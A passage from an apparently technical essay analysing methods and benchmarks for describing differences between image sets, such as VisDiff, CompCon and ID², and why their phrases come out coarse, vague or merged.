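The choice of captioner made a bigger difference. Replacing BLIP-2's short captions with LLaVA-1.5's long ones lowered the hard scores to 0.51 and 0.70, below those of GPT-4V looking at the grid. The comparison of the two versions of Stable Diffusion used LLaVA-1.5, so the 0.61 came from a different configuration than the one that produced "vibrant colors". That comparison also used the prompts, which may have made up for some of the loss.

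### A poor ranker can be worse than none

Keeping GPT-4's candidates in their original order, without a ranker, scored 0.54 for the first phrase and 0.68 for the best of five on the hard pairs. CLIP ranking raised these scores to 0.61 and 0.80. The larger gain in the best of five suggests that GPT-4 often proposed a good phrase but listed it below the top five.

The question-based rankers did worse than no ranker. Asking LLaVA-1.5 whether each image fits the phrase lowered the first-phrase score to 0.38, and asking Vicuna about the captions lowered it to 0.31. Checking a phrase on every image helps only if the checker is better at telling the sets apart than the proposer was at guessing the difference.

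How the CLIP scores are turned into a ranking matters much less. On the hard pairs, sorting by p-value instead of AUROC gave 0.58, and sorting by the difference between the average similarities gave 0.60.

### Mixing the sets

In each VisDiffBench pair, nearly all the images in one set are meant to fit a description, and nearly none in the other set are. Real image models rarely differ so cleanly, so Dunlap and colleagues swapped images between the two sets of each hard pair and ran VisDiff again. They use "purity" to measure how separate the sets remain. They swap no images at 100% purity and half of them at 0%, which makes the two sets statistically identical.

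At 40% purity, Acc@1 was 0.49, compared with 0.63 for the unmixed sets. If purity falls linearly as more images are swapped, 40% purity means that 30% of the images were swapped between the sets. The right answer then fits 70% of set A and 30% of set B, so its V, the difference in frequency, is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Since purity equals V here, the test can be compared with a real case. The white lines that distinguish the two versions of Stable Diffusion have a V of only about 0.08, so a system that performs well at 0.4 may still perform poorly on them.

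At 0% purity there was no difference to find, and VisDiff's score was close to zero, as it should be, because the t-test filtered out the candidates.

### How people did on the same pairs

The annotators also wrote down up to five differences of their own, usually one or two, before they received the official answer. They judged that the official answer matched one of these in 76% of cases. Dunlap and colleagues take this as an indication of human performance. They add that models outperform people on some pairs, such as Gothic and Modernist architecture, where knowing the names of styles helps.

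Averaged over all 187 pairs, VisDiff scores about 0.75 for its first phrase and 0.90 for the best of five. Comparing these scores with the annotators' 76% doesn't show that VisDiff is about as good as a person, because the annotators judged their own phrases after seeing the answer and could not give half marks. If they counted "animals in the snow" as a match for "dogs in the snow", their marking was generous. If they counted it as a miss, the comparison is unfair to them, because VisDiff gets half marks for such phrases.

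### ID²: differences that appear only for some prompts

VisDiffBench contains sets of images but no prompts, so it can't test whether a system finds differences that depend on the prompt. For CompCon, Dunlap and colleagues built a second benchmark, ID² (Input-Dependent Differences), with 60 such differences. Each pairs a visual attribute with a kind of prompt, such as red roses with prompts about love and romance, or neon colours with prompts for calm and peaceful scenes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote some of the differences, and the team wrote others.

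No two generators are known to differ in exactly these ways, so the team simulated the second model. GPT-4o writes a prompt such as "A quiet lake surrounded by forest at dawn" and an altered copy that adds neon colours. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo generates an image from each prompt. The system under test receives both images but only the original prompt, as if one model had added the neon colours unprompted.

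Each difference has 50 prompts of this kind, with three pairs of images per prompt. The team also added pairs for 200 unrelated prompts as distractors. Both images in a distractor pair come from the same unaltered prompt and differ only in their random noise. The difference therefore appears for 50 of 250 prompts, or 20%. This is still more common than Stable Diffusion's white borders, but much more realistic than comparing a set of only dogs with a set of only cats.

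A judge, again GPT-4o, marks the attribute and the description of the prompts separately:

| System | Attribute, first / best of five | Prompt description, first / best of five |
|---|---|---|
| CompCon, five rounds | 0.60 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.78 |
| CompCon, one round | same attribute step | 0.59 / 0.72 |
| VisDiff | 0.47 / 0.62 | not applicable |
| TF-IDF | 0.23 / 0.37 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Language model only | 0.08 / 0.24 | 0.03 / 0.28 |

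TF-IDF counts words to find phrases that are more frequent in one set of texts than in the other. The language-model-only system puts the captions for 50 prompts into a single query and asks GPT-4o for the attributes and the prompts that cause them. Only about ten of the 50 prompts show the difference, so GPT-4o has to notice it in the captions, recognize that it recurs, and say what those prompts have in common, all in one answer. Its first attribute scored 0.08, which suggests that pasting a batch of captions into a chatbot and asking what changed may not identify the true difference.

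CompCon's lead over VisDiff is 0.13 for the first attribute but only 0.06 for the best of five, so VisDiff often listed a reasonable attribute but ranked another above it. The comparison also favours CompCon in that it used GPT-4o to examine the images directly, while VisDiff and TF-IDF used captions from the much weaker LLaVA-1.5. In one test where the true attribute was venetian blinds, CompCon returned "striped window blinds" and VisDiff returned "wooden floor", perhaps partly because LLaVA-1.5's captions omitted the blinds.

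The team's test with other models helps to separate the method's effect from the model's. When they replaced GPT-4o with IDEFICS, a small open VLM, for the image step only, the first-attribute score was 0.56, still well above VisDiff's, so the gain doesn't depend on using GPT-4o to process the images. When they also replaced the language model with the small Llama 3, the attribute scores dropped to 0.39 and 0.43. Dunlap and colleagues write that this fully open version still outperforms the baselines. That is true for prompt descriptions, where it scored 0.46 and 0.60, but its attribute scores are below VisDiff's 0.47 and 0.62.

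CompCon tolerated random mistakes by the VLM. When the team made the VLM propose attributes without seeing any image in a quarter of cases, the first-attribute score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. One correct proposal is enough, because the CLIP step can then rank it above the invented ones.

Four PhD students checked a sample of the benchmark. They confirmed that the attribute was there in all 40 annotations, and in 36 they had already written a matching one. They had also written a matching prompt description in 34 of 40. These differences are evidently not hard for a person to see, and CompCon's 0.60 leaves considerable room for improvement.

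### Better descriptions of each set

A fuller description of each set might help if short captions leave out the details that matter. Riccio, Galati and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ImageSet2Text* with a system that describes one set of images at a time. GPT-4o-mini generates a question about ten random images, such as what colours appear in the landscape, and condenses the answers into a claim about the whole set. The system then checks the claim against every image using CLIP embeddings. If the claim holds for at least 80% of the images, the system keeps it and moves on to a more detailed question. To find a difference between two sets, the team described each one separately and gave VisDiff's proposer the two structured descriptions instead of captions.

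On the 150 web-scraped pairs in VisDiffBench, this gave first-phrase scores of 0.90, 0.77 and 0.66 for the easy, medium and hard levels, compared with 0.88, 0.75 and 0.61 for VisDiff. The best-of-five scores were 0.99, 0.89 and 0.82, compared with 0.99, 0.86 and 0.80. The scores match or exceed VisDiff's at every level, but the largest gain, in the first-phrase score on hard pairs, is only two and a half marks out of 50. The VisDiff figures are identical to those from 2023, so they appear to be copied from the old results rather than rerun with newer models. The improvement may come from the descriptions, from GPT-4o-mini, or from both.

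Riccio and colleagues also chose between four versions of their system by testing them on 15 of these pairs. The version they kept scored 0.90 and the next best 0.77, a gap of two marks. Choosing the version on part of the test slightly inflates the final score. Their comparison on six pairs where VisDiff had failed is perhaps more convincing. Their system gave a better answer on five, including a pair that BLIP-2's generic captions had failed to separate, cupcakes topped with buttercream and cupcakes topped with fondant.

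The 80% rule limits how well this approach can compare two image generators. It suits VisDiffBench, where almost every image in a set fits the description. But white borders as rare as Stable Diffusion's would fail the check, so the description would omit them before the comparison began.

### Newer vision-language models on driving images

In September 2026, Truetsch and colleagues introduced AD-Diff Bench, a benchmark of 320 pairs of driving-image sets. They built 180 pairs from image searches, as in VisDiffBench, and 60 from human annotations in three driving datasets. These annotations can distinguish parked cars from cars that have stopped with a driver inside. For the remaining 80, they used CLIP to pick the 100 images that best matched a keyword and paired them with random images of the same kind of object. All the images in a pair show the same kind of object, with a red box around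 the relevant one.

They repeated VisDiff's three proposal methods with a single newer model, the open VLM Qwen3-VL-30B, and ranked the results with SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP. They also tried a single-stage method, in which the VLM receives 100 images from each set and returns a ranked list directly.

| Method | Web search | Annotations | CLIP selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, then ranker | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.64 / 0.80 |
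| Captions, then ranker | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.81 |
| Embeddings, then ranker | 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 0.55 |
| Images, single stage | 0.64 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.62 |

Captions no longer have a clear advantage over direct viewing, even on the subtle differences in the annotated sets, where they lead by only 0.04. Truetsch and colleagues attribute this to progress in VLMs, which now accept images one by one instead of shrunk into a grid. The 2023 result on hard pairs was therefore probably due more to the grid format than to the captions.

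We can't infer a lack of progress from the image method's score of 0.59 on the hard web-search pairs here and VisDiff's 0.61 in 2023. The two benchmarks used different pairs and different judges, and Qwen3-VL-30B is far weaker than the strongest VLM of 2026. The scores on the sets chosen with CLIP also need some caution, because the ranker scores a phrase in much the same way as CLIP chose the images.

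The scores were lowest on the annotated sets, which are also the closest to real data. Driving cameras produce small, blurred and badly lit patches, and some of the differences are hard even for people to see.

Truetsch and colleagues also studied rare differences by diluting both sets with images that don't fit the true difference. At a concentration of 0.5, half of the target set is original images. Accuracy was stable down to a concentration of about 0.5 and then dropped rapidly, most of all for the single-stage method. No method worked reliably at very low concentrations. For scale, 42 of the 784,444 vehicles in one of the driving datasets are ambulances.

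When the two sets were shuffled together completely, leaving no difference between them, the single-stage method still named the original difference in 35% of cases, apparently by picking out two kinds of picture in the mixture and treating them as the two sets. A user comparing two image models would take this false answer as a finding. A ranker protects against this because it compares averages over each whole set, and the shuffled sets have the same average.

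### How far to trust the judge

All these scores depend on a language model's marking. To check GPT-4's marking, Dunlap and colleagues had four people mark 200 of the proposed differences and compared their average marks with GPT-4's. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It was much lower for GPT-3.5 as a judge (0.62) and for BLEU, which counts shared runs of words (0.14).

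A correlation can't reveal a consistently harsh or lenient judge, because that judge would still rank the answers in the right order. GPT-4 was too harsh in at least one known case. When VisDiff compared green apples in a basket with red apples in a basket, its answer was "Green apples", and GPT-4 gave it half a mark even though the basket is the same in both sets. Errors like this make a system look less accurate than it is.

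Truetsch and colleagues report more informative figures for their judge, the open language model gpt-oss-120b. They marked over 1,000 VisDiffBench answers by hand. The judge gave the same mark for 80.3% of them, and its average error was 0.104. If every disagreement had been by half a mark, the average error would have been 0.197 × 0.5 = 0.0985. The small difference implies that only about 1% of the answers were off by a full mark. The judge therefore rarely confuses a match with a miss, and nearly all its errors are about whether an answer deserves the half mark, which is unfortunately what separates a precise phrase from a coarse one.

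For ID², three people marked 25 predictions. The weighted kappa was 0.635 between GPT-4o, the judge, and the three people, and 0.667 among the three themselves. GPT-4o thus seems to agree with people about as well as they agree with one another, though 25 predictions is a small sample. The kappa of 0.667 also means that people often disagree about these marks.

The two benchmarks also give half marks for different things. VisDiffBench requires the phrase to be more true of set A, while ID² only requires it to be related to the answer. On ID², "a red color palette" earns half a mark when the answer is flames, even though a model could draw many more red pictures without drawing any flames. A score of 0.60 on ID² can therefore reflect weaker answers than 0.60 on VisDiffBench.

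Scores can be far lower when the judge gives no half marks. Riccio and colleagues used a true-or-false judge to test their system's captions on 116 groups of web images and 105 groups of paintings. The judge accepted 34.5% of the captions for the web images and 24.8% for the paintings, both higher than for any other system tested. When 198 people rated the accuracy of the system's longer descriptions of some VisDiffBench sets, the average was 3.76 out of 5. These ratings covered different material, so they don't contradict the judge's scores, but a description can evidently satisfy readers without matching a reference.

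The judges in these benchmarks compare each phrase with the answer key, without seeing the images. A phrase that correctly describes an unplanned difference between the two image sets therefore scores zero, just as a made-up difference would. Web searches introduce many unplanned differences. For example, a search for a cat to the left of a dog often returns images with the cat on the right.

### What the benchmarks leave untested

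The differences in VisDiffBench and ID² were written down first, and images were then matched to them. Every difference is therefore one that a person or a language model could put into a short phrase before seeing any images. Differences between two real image models may be harder to describe. One model may render skin slightly more smoothly, or arrange its backgrounds in a way that has no common name. A high benchmark score is no evidence that a system would describe such a difference well.

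The benchmarks also cover a limited range of differences. Dunlap and colleagues note that VisDiffBench covers mostly objects, styles and actions, and lacks differences in position, size and image quality, all of which might well change between versions of a generator. ID² is closer to the task, but its images show an attribute because the prompt included it. Adding "neon colors" to a prompt tends to produce obvious neon, whereas the two versions of Stable Diffusion differed only slightly in saturation. Because a single generator draws both sets, ID² also lacks the many background differences that two separately trained models would show. None of the three benchmarks includes sets built from the mistakes of two classifiers.

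When real image sets have no answer key, someone has to check each phrase against other evidence. Truetsch and colleagues did this for pictures of pedestrians in Singapore and Boston and found support for all of the top eight phrases, five of which concerned construction workers or building sites. The AUROCs were very low, for example 0.547 for "people wearing work vests", so a true difference can score barely above 0.5, the value for no separation. Dataset annotations can directly confirm that there are more construction workers. For "people wearing t-shirts", nobody had counted T-shirts, and the evidence was that Singapore averages 27.8 °C and Boston 11.0 °C, which only makes the phrase plausible.

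## Coarseness: why the wording is broader or vaguer than the difference

One of the hard pairs in VisDiffBench compares cupcakes topped with fondant, a smooth sheet of sugar icing, with cupcakes topped with buttercream, a soft icing that bakers pipe into swirls. VisDiff missed the difference, and Dunlap and colleagues blame generic captions. The topping is the most visible part of a cupcake, so the images almost certainly showed it, and the detail was lost somewhere between the images and the summary.

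The topping can be lost at several steps. The captioner may omit it, or a VLM may fail to detect it in a shrunken grid. Even if a caption mentions it, the language model still has to pick it out from among 40 captions and include it in its output, under instructions that favour short, general phrases. The result may be a broader phrase such as "decorated cupcakes", because broad words are more likely to be kept at each step.

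### Captioners name the category more often than the detail

A caption like "a cupcake with pink frosting" is true of both toppings. How much of the difference is left in the captions depends on how often the captioner mentions the topping. Let m be the share of images with an attribute whose captions mention it. If m is the same for both image models, and the captioner never mentions an attribute that isn't there, then

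V in the captions = m × V in the images

If all of B's cupcakes have fondant and none of A's do, V is 1 in the images. With m = 0.1, V is only 0.1 in the captions, or two captions out of 20.

Broad words lose less. In the invented street scenes, wet pavement and water of any kind both have a gap of 50 points between A and B. Now suppose the captioner mentions water in some form for 80% of the pictures that have any, but mentions wet pavement for only 30% of the pictures that show it. A sample of 20 street scenes from each model would then give, on average:

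| Phrase | Pictures, A and B | Captions, A and B | Gap in captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet pavement | 2 and 12 | 0.6 and 3.6 | 3 |
| Water | 5 and 15 | 4 and 12 | 8 |

The language model receives only the captions, so "water" is the better-supported answer, even though "wet pavement" fits the images equally well. The preference for the coarser phrase comes from the captioner. The 80% and 30% are made up, but captions would still mention water more often than wet pavement, because every caption that mentions wet pavement also mentions water, and the reverse isn't true.

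Captioners also differ a lot in which details they mention, so the choice of captioner partly determines which differences anyone can find. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o caption the same 10,000 images with three different prompts, which gave 30,000 captions per model. Terms for a particular shade, rather than plain "red" or "blue", appeared in 55% of Gemini's captions, 44% of Claude's and 23% of GPT-4o's. If two image models differed only in shade, more than three quarters of GPT-4o's captions would not help to find the difference. But Claude mentioned leading lines, framing and similar guides for the eye more often than Gemini did, in 87% of its captions against 67%.

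### What the grid removes

Shrinking 40 images to fit in one grid removes fine detail, as the white borders in the Stable Diffusion comparison illustrate. The edge detector searched for lines 5 to 20 pixels thick in images 512 pixels wide. In a grid 1,000 pixels wide with ten images to a row, those lines are only 1 to 4 pixels thick. CompCon puts three images in a row, so in a grid of the same width each image is 333 pixels wide and the lines are 3 to 13 pixels thick. Shrinking the images would probably also obscure the difference between smooth and piped icing. Newer VLMs that accept images one by one avoid most of this loss.

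The venetian blinds in ID² are the best-documented case of a detail that one method reported and others missed. The prompts asked for small dining rooms and living rooms, such as "A snug corner for relaxation", and one picture in each pair had blinds. CompCon, which gave GPT-4o the images, returned "striped window blinds". The two methods that worked from captions returned "wooden floor" (VisDiff) and "natural light" (TF-IDF). Dunlap and colleagues think the captions lacked fine detail, which matters most when the two pictures show similar scenes. If both show a cosy dining room, a caption that mentions only the table and chairs doesn't distinguish them.

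"Wooden floor" names a different part of the room, so it omits the blinds rather than describing them coarsely, and it gives a reader no reason to check the windows. "Natural light" is a little better, since light coming through blinds might well have led a captioner to mention it. Even CompCon's phrase is slightly too broad, because it would also fit a roller blind with printed stripes.

### One phrase for forty captions

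GPT-4 has to find a description that holds across many captions, and the more varied the images are, the broader that description will be. When VisDiff compared two classifiers, CLIP and ResNet, over the 100 classes where CLIP had the largest lead, one of its top phrases was "people interacting with objects". Dunlap and colleagues then ran it on single classes, and the phrases were more specific. For missiles, "People posing with large missiles" was more common among the images that only CLIP got right. For tobacco shops the phrase was "Sign hanging from the side of a building", and for pot pies it was "Comparison of food size to coins".

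The larger comparison could not have produced a phrase about missiles, because if the classes are equally common, only about one in five samples of 20 images contains a missile. The broad phrase is a reasonable summary of 100 classes, but it would not lead anyone to guess that coins next to pies matter. Splitting the images first gives more specific wording, but it leaves fewer images in each comparison and so produces more chance findings. For two text-to-image models, the natural split is by kind of prompt.

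Splitting doesn't guarantee that the most specific phrase comes first. In the "horizontal bar" class, Dunlap and colleagues looked through the photographs and found that ImageNetV2 included the men's high bar event at the 2012 Olympics. VisDiff's top three phrases were "Men's gymnastics events", "London 2012 Olympics" and "Gymnastics event in 2013". GPT-4 had written the informative phrase, but it ranked second, between a broader phrase and one with the wrong year. A reader who hasn't seen the photographs can't tell which to believe.

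If the captions contain nothing useful, GPT-4 may describe the captions themselves. In a comparison of bonsai trees, it proposed "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption", even though its instructions forbid comments on the captions.

### Instructions that ask for a general word

Some of the coarseness is deliberate. Dunlap and colleagues give GPT-4 seven examples of badly worded answers with corrections, and four of the corrections replace a list with its category. "Various nature environments like lakes, forests, and mountains" becomes "nature". Cars, trucks, boats and RVs become "vehicles", and a cockroach, a dragonfly and a grasshopper become "insects".

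The wording is broad because CLIP ranks the phrases. The instructions for text-to-image models require each phrase to work as a caption for CLIP, and a long list makes a poor caption because few pictures show everything on it. A broader word like "nature" avoids that problem, but it also covers deserts and beaches, which may not differ between the models at all. Since GPT-4 may propose ten phrases per round, it could have put "lakes", "forests" and "mountains" on separate lines, which would keep the detail and still suit CLIP.

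Another correction turns "More realistic images" into "realistic images", because CLIP scores one image at a time and "more" requires a comparison. The correction removes every indication of degree, so a rise in saturation of a few percent can only appear as "vibrant colors", which sounds like a difference in kind.

It's unclear how much these rules matter, because the published tests don't include a run without them. They don't rule out specific answers, since VisDiff returned "Sushi with salmon" and "Men wearing Rolex watches" with the same instructions, both from hard pairs.

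For CompCon, Dunlap and colleagues ask GPT-4o for small details as well as glaring ones, but they limit each attribute to five words. That is enough for "cupcakes with smooth fondant icing" but not for an attribute together with the prompts that trigger it. CompCon describes those prompts separately.

The prompt descriptions start out coarse too. For the venetian blinds, the first round gave "Indoor settings" and "Spatial organization". The fifth gave "Cozy environments" and "Compact Comfort", which convey that the rooms are small but don't mention dining or living rooms. CompCon limits this problem somewhat by testing each description on new prompts. A description that is too broad produces many prompts that don't trigger the attribute, which lowers the description's score. For an attribute about circular mandala designs, the share of new prompts that triggered it rose from 12% in the first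 round to 76% in the last. Breadth doesn't lower an attribute's own score in the same way, since a broad phrase can separate the pictures as well as a precise one.

### Longer captions did not help

If short captions lose the detail, longer ones ought to bring it back. Dunlap and colleagues tried this by replacing BLIP-2's captions with LLaVA-1.5's (41 against 391 characters on average). Each cell gives the score for the first phrase and for the best of five:

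| Level | BLIP-2, short | LLaVA-1.5, long |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.98 |
| Medium | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 0.85 |
| Hard | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.70 |
| ImageNet variants | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.93 |

Long captions should have helped most on the hard pairs, which depend most on detail, but this is the only group where they did clearly worse. Dunlap and colleagues say the two perform similarly. Averaged over all 187 pairs, that is fair for the first phrase (0.75 against 0.74) and a bit generous for the best of five (0.90 against 0.86). On the hard pairs, the gap is 0.10 on both measures, or five full marks out of 50. That gap is larger than repeated runs of one configuration would suggest, but 50 pairs is a small sample.

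One possible reason is that the extra words carry little detail, so a caption nearly ten times as long can be far less than ten times as informative. In the last two sentences of LLaVA's four-sentence caption for a picture of an apple tree, some apples are described as closer to the top and others near the bottom, and the tree as looking like a healthy source of fresh fruit. Both descriptions would fit almost any apple tree. The caption for the other model's picture also ends by mentioning a healthy source of fresh fruit.

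Longer captions may also reduce accuracy simply because they contain more text. Forty short captions come to about 1,600 characters and forty long ones to about 15,600, as much text as 190 short captions per set. In the test of sample size, accuracy fell when GPT-4 received more than 20 short captions per set. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that the amount of text may be why the shorter captions did slightly better.

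Even accurate detail can mislead in a small sample. If 20% of the pictures in each set have a certain property, and 20 pictures are drawn from each, there is about an 8% chance that at least four more of A's pictures have it than B's. If the captions mention 50 such properties, about four will look like differences. The ranker should discard these later, but they still take up places among GPT-4's ten proposals.

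Finally, the cause may not be caption length at all, but that LLaVA-1.5 was worse than BLIP-2 at recognizing fine differences. The published comparison can't separate this from the other explanations because the captioner and the caption length changed together.

Some simple tests could separate the effect of caption length from that of the captioner. Cutting LLaVA's captions to their first sentence changes only the length, so if the scores recover, the extra text was the problem. Padding BLIP-2's captions with irrelevant sentences would measure the harm from length alone. The most useful test is probably to count how many captions mention the true attribute, which is the m from the formula above. If "fondant" appears in half the captions for the fondant cupcakes and GPT-4 still misses it, longer captions won't help. If it appears in none, the captioner should be given a better question,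 such as what the topping is made of. Dunlap and colleagues expect that captioning prompts tailored to the subject would help in cases like this.

The blinds example is another reason to doubt that longer captions would fix the coarse wording. VisDiff used LLaVA-1.5 as its captioner on ID² too, but still answered "wooden floor".

### Turning descriptions back into pictures

Another way to measure how much a description keeps is to have an image generator draw it. Kodathala and Vunnam (2025), in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, did this with 150 prompts. Gemini's image model drew a picture for each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash described the picture, and the image model drew a second picture from the description. They then compared the two pictures on three measures:

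- LPIPS, a distance between the features that a neural network extracts from two images, was above 0.5 in 99.3% of cases.
- SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at matching positions and equals 1 for identical images, was below 0.5 in 91.5%.
- The distance between the overall colour statistics was above the chosen threshold in 19.9%.

(These percentages fit 141 pairs better than 150, so a few pairs may have dropped out.)

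Passing an image through text may lose a great deal, as Kodathala and Vunnam conclude, but their experiment doesn't show how much. An image generator draws a different picture every time, even from the same text. If the second picture has the same rabbit a little further to the left, SSIM falls although the description lost nothing. The study lacks the obvious control, which is to generate two pictures from each original prompt and measure the distance between them. Colour may have scored best only because the colour measure ignores where the colours are in the picture.

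The descriptions are more encouraging than the scores. Gemini wrote more than 200 words about one picture of a white fantasy creature, and mentioned the pink paw pads and the moss on the tree trunks. A captioner this thorough would probably mention fondant. With recent VLMs, the detail may be lost later, when a model condenses 40 such descriptions into one phrase.

Tao and colleagues tested whether the differences between three captioners carry over into pictures made from their captions. They trained one classifier to identify which captioner wrote a caption, and it was right 99.7% of the time. They then used the image generator FLUX.1-schnell to make pictures from the captions and trained another classifier to identify the captioner from the picture. It was right 49.85% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%. The same kind of classifier can do this sort of task, since it reached 76.7%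 when telling apart three collections of natural images. People were also more accurate with captions (78%) than with pictures (42%).

Writing style explains little of this. When Tao and colleagues had another language model paraphrase the captions, the text classifier's accuracy stayed above 95%. When they reduced the captions to keywords, it was still 92.86%, compared with 43.22% for pictures drawn from the keywords. The captioners evidently differ in what they mention. This is a good reason to use the same captioner for both image models, because with a different captioner for each, a language model would find many differences that have nothing to do with the images.

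Most of the drop from 99.7% to about 50%, however, happens when the generator draws the image, so it doesn't measure what captions lose. Tao and colleagues tested CLIP and T5, the two text encoders that such generators use to read a prompt. They could still identify the captioner from the encoder's output in 94.14% of cases for CLIP and 99.74% for T5. The details reached the generator, but it didn't draw them, for instance when a caption specified a high angle and the picture came out at eye level. A difference summary involves no drawing, so this loss doesn't affect it.

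VisDiff's ranker tests come closer to measuring what captions leave out, and they do not require regenerating any images. On the ImageNet variants, which differ mostly in style, setting or weather, the top-ranked phrase scored 0.78 when the ranker answered questions about the images and 0.42 when it answered the same questions about the captions. Different models answered the questions in the two cases, so the captions may not account for the whole gap.

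### Where vague phrases come from

Some vague phrases come from the captions. Two of the Gemini descriptions that Kodathala and Vunnam print are of very different pictures, the white creature in its forest and an ancient stone shrine above the sea. Both end with a sentence about mood that contains the word "wonder". A language model looking for what many captions share will find such words more easily than any visible detail, because the details change from picture to picture.

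The instructions also encourage vagueness. The examples of good answers that Dunlap and colleagues give GPT-4 include "low quality" and "a joyful atmosphere". VisDiff also lacks a step like the one VibeCheck uses for text, which checks whether people agree on what a phrase means. CLIP returns a similarity for any phrase, even a vague one.

Phrases can separate two sets of images well even when some of them are vague. Dunlap and colleagues compared the photographs that people remember best with those they remember least. Of the 25 best phrases for the memorable photographs, seven contain the word "humorous". They then used CLIP to match each photograph to the closest of 50 phrases, 25 for each set, and the matches correctly predicted whether a photograph was memorable 89.8% of the time. The list also includes concrete phrases like "tattoos on human skin", so it isn't clear how much the humorous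 ones contributed. But a good score doesn't mean that a phrase is clear enough for someone to act on.

A vague phrase can still be a useful lead. When VisDiff compared all of ImageNetV2 with ImageNet, its highest-scoring phrase was "photos taken from Instagram". The photographs' metadata records when people uploaded them to Flickr, so the phrase is better read as a label for a certain look. Dunlap and colleagues guessed that it reflected the age of the photographs. The upload dates supported this guess, since ImageNetV2's photographs date from 2012 to 2014 and ImageNet's are older. A person had to turn "Instagram" into "more recent photographs", which is a claim that can be checked.

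### General and specific wording in text models

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares a method that summarizes differences in words with one that starts from something much more specific. The first method, which is the closest counterpart in text to summarizing captions, has a language model list the differences between two chatbots' responses to each prompt, groups similar differences, and writes one sentence for each group.

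The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active on any given text. Kempf and colleagues run both chatbots' responses through the same language model, select the features that are active in more of one chatbot's responses than the other's, and have a language model describe them.

They measured accuracy as the share of cases in which a phrase picks the right chatbot, counting only response pairs where a judge found the behaviour. They also had three language models rate how abstract each phrase is, from 1 for a matter of single words or symbols to 5 for a broad tendency. Some behaviours turned up in both methods' lists, in different words:

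| Behaviour | Summaries: accuracy, abstraction | Autoencoder: accuracy, abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Uses tables | 96.5%, 3.0 | 95.7%, 1.33 |
| Uses headings and sections | 70.0%, 3.0 | 78.7%, 2.67 |
| Gives harmful advice | 100%, 5.0 | 91.1%, 3.33 |

According to the summary method, the newer version of Gemini uses tables "to present organized and structured information". According to the autoencoder method, it uses more of the pipe and hyphen characters that draw tables. The two descriptions are almost equally accurate, even though the first is more general.

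Across all phrases, the summaries averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 for abstraction in the three comparisons, and the autoencoder phrases between 2.4 and 3.5. Both methods averaged above 87% accuracy in the two comparisons where Kempf and colleagues used a model with deliberately altered behaviour. Between the two versions of Gemini, where the differences were subtler, the summaries averaged 63.4% and the autoencoder phrases 72.3%. General wording may therefore be somewhat less accurate when the difference is small, as it usually is between two versions of an image generator.

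More specific wording was not always more informative. For the harmful-advice model, one autoencoder phrase begins with its use of connecting words like "as" and "or", a detail users hardly need. Only the summaries mentioned that this model's average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. But only the autoencoder method clearly identified the newer Gemini's greater use of mathematical notation, with the share of responses containing equations rising from 5.2% to 11.1%.

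Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the final phrases for both methods, so the difference in abstraction probably comes from its input, which was general descriptions for one method and features tied to particular words for the other. If the same holds for images, a summarizer that starts from captions will tend towards general wording however capable it is. This is only an analogy, since Kempf and colleagues tested text models. Their abstraction ratings also came from language models.

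### When the narrow phrase wins, and when the broad one is right

The pipeline's wording can also be too narrow. In the test with birds and airplanes, "images of seagulls in flight" got a higher AUROC than "birds in flight". This couldn't happen with a flawless yes-or-no detector, because every seagull is a bird. If 40 of the 100 bird pictures show seagulls, V is 0.4 for seagulls and 1 for birds. CLIP similarity doesn't follow this logic. Perhaps "birds in flight" fits an airplane against the sky fairly well, and mentioning seagulls lowers the airplanes' scores more than the birds'.

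A broad phrase can also be the right answer, and a simple count shows when. If the narrow category lies entirely within the broad one, then

V(broad) = V(narrow) + V(broad but not narrow)

Among the street scenes alone, all of the 0.50 difference in how common water is comes from wet pavement, so "water" is coarse. For the birds, seagulls account for 0.4 of the difference of 1 and other birds for 0.6, so "seagulls" is too narrow. The "dining table" photographs, where "people posing for a picture" beat "birthday party", need the same check, which means counting posed pictures among the photographs that don't show birthday parties.

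This count needs yes-or-no answers from people or a reliable VLM. CLIP scores can't replace those answers because, as the seagull phrase shows, the scores don't add up in this way. VisDiff's top three phrases for ImageNetV2's palaces were "East Asian architecture", one about the Forbidden City in Beijing, and one about red buildings with Chinese writing. If the Forbidden City accounts for the whole difference, the first phrase is coarse. If other East Asian palaces are also more common in ImageNetV2, the first phrase is the best of the three. Someone has to count those other palaces to find out.

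## Merging: one phrase for several separate differences

A merged phrase covers several differences without separating them. "Cinematic", for example, could mean warm light, blurred backgrounds or both, and either can change without the other. A coarse phrase describes a single difference too broadly, as "water" did for wet pavement.

A phrase can cover several things without merging separate differences. For example, "birds" is the right word if every kind of bird is more common in model A's images, but it would merge two opposite differences if model A drew more seagulls and model B drew more pigeons.

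Merging can also happen across prompts. If A draws flames only when a prompt mentions anger, the phrase "flames" gives the right attribute but leaves out the condition, so readers may think A draws flames in general.

### One score for three different models

Suppose "cinematic" fits any image with warm light or a blurred background, and model B never produces either. Here are three ways in which model A might differ from B:

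| Model A's images | Warm light | Blur | Both at once | "Cinematic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and blur always together | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Light and blur never together | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Warm light only | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

For all three models, "cinematic" fits 50% of A's images and none of B's, so V is 0.5 and a perfect yes-or-no detector gives an AUROC of ½ + 0.5/2 = 0.75. The phrase is coarse for the model with only warm light and merged for the other two, so the score doesn't even show which fault the phrase has.

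The reason is that the score depends only on a total:

rate of "cinematic" = rate of warm light + rate of blur − rate of both

Many combinations of rates give the same total. If warm light and blur occurred independently, a rate of 29.3% for each would also give 50%.

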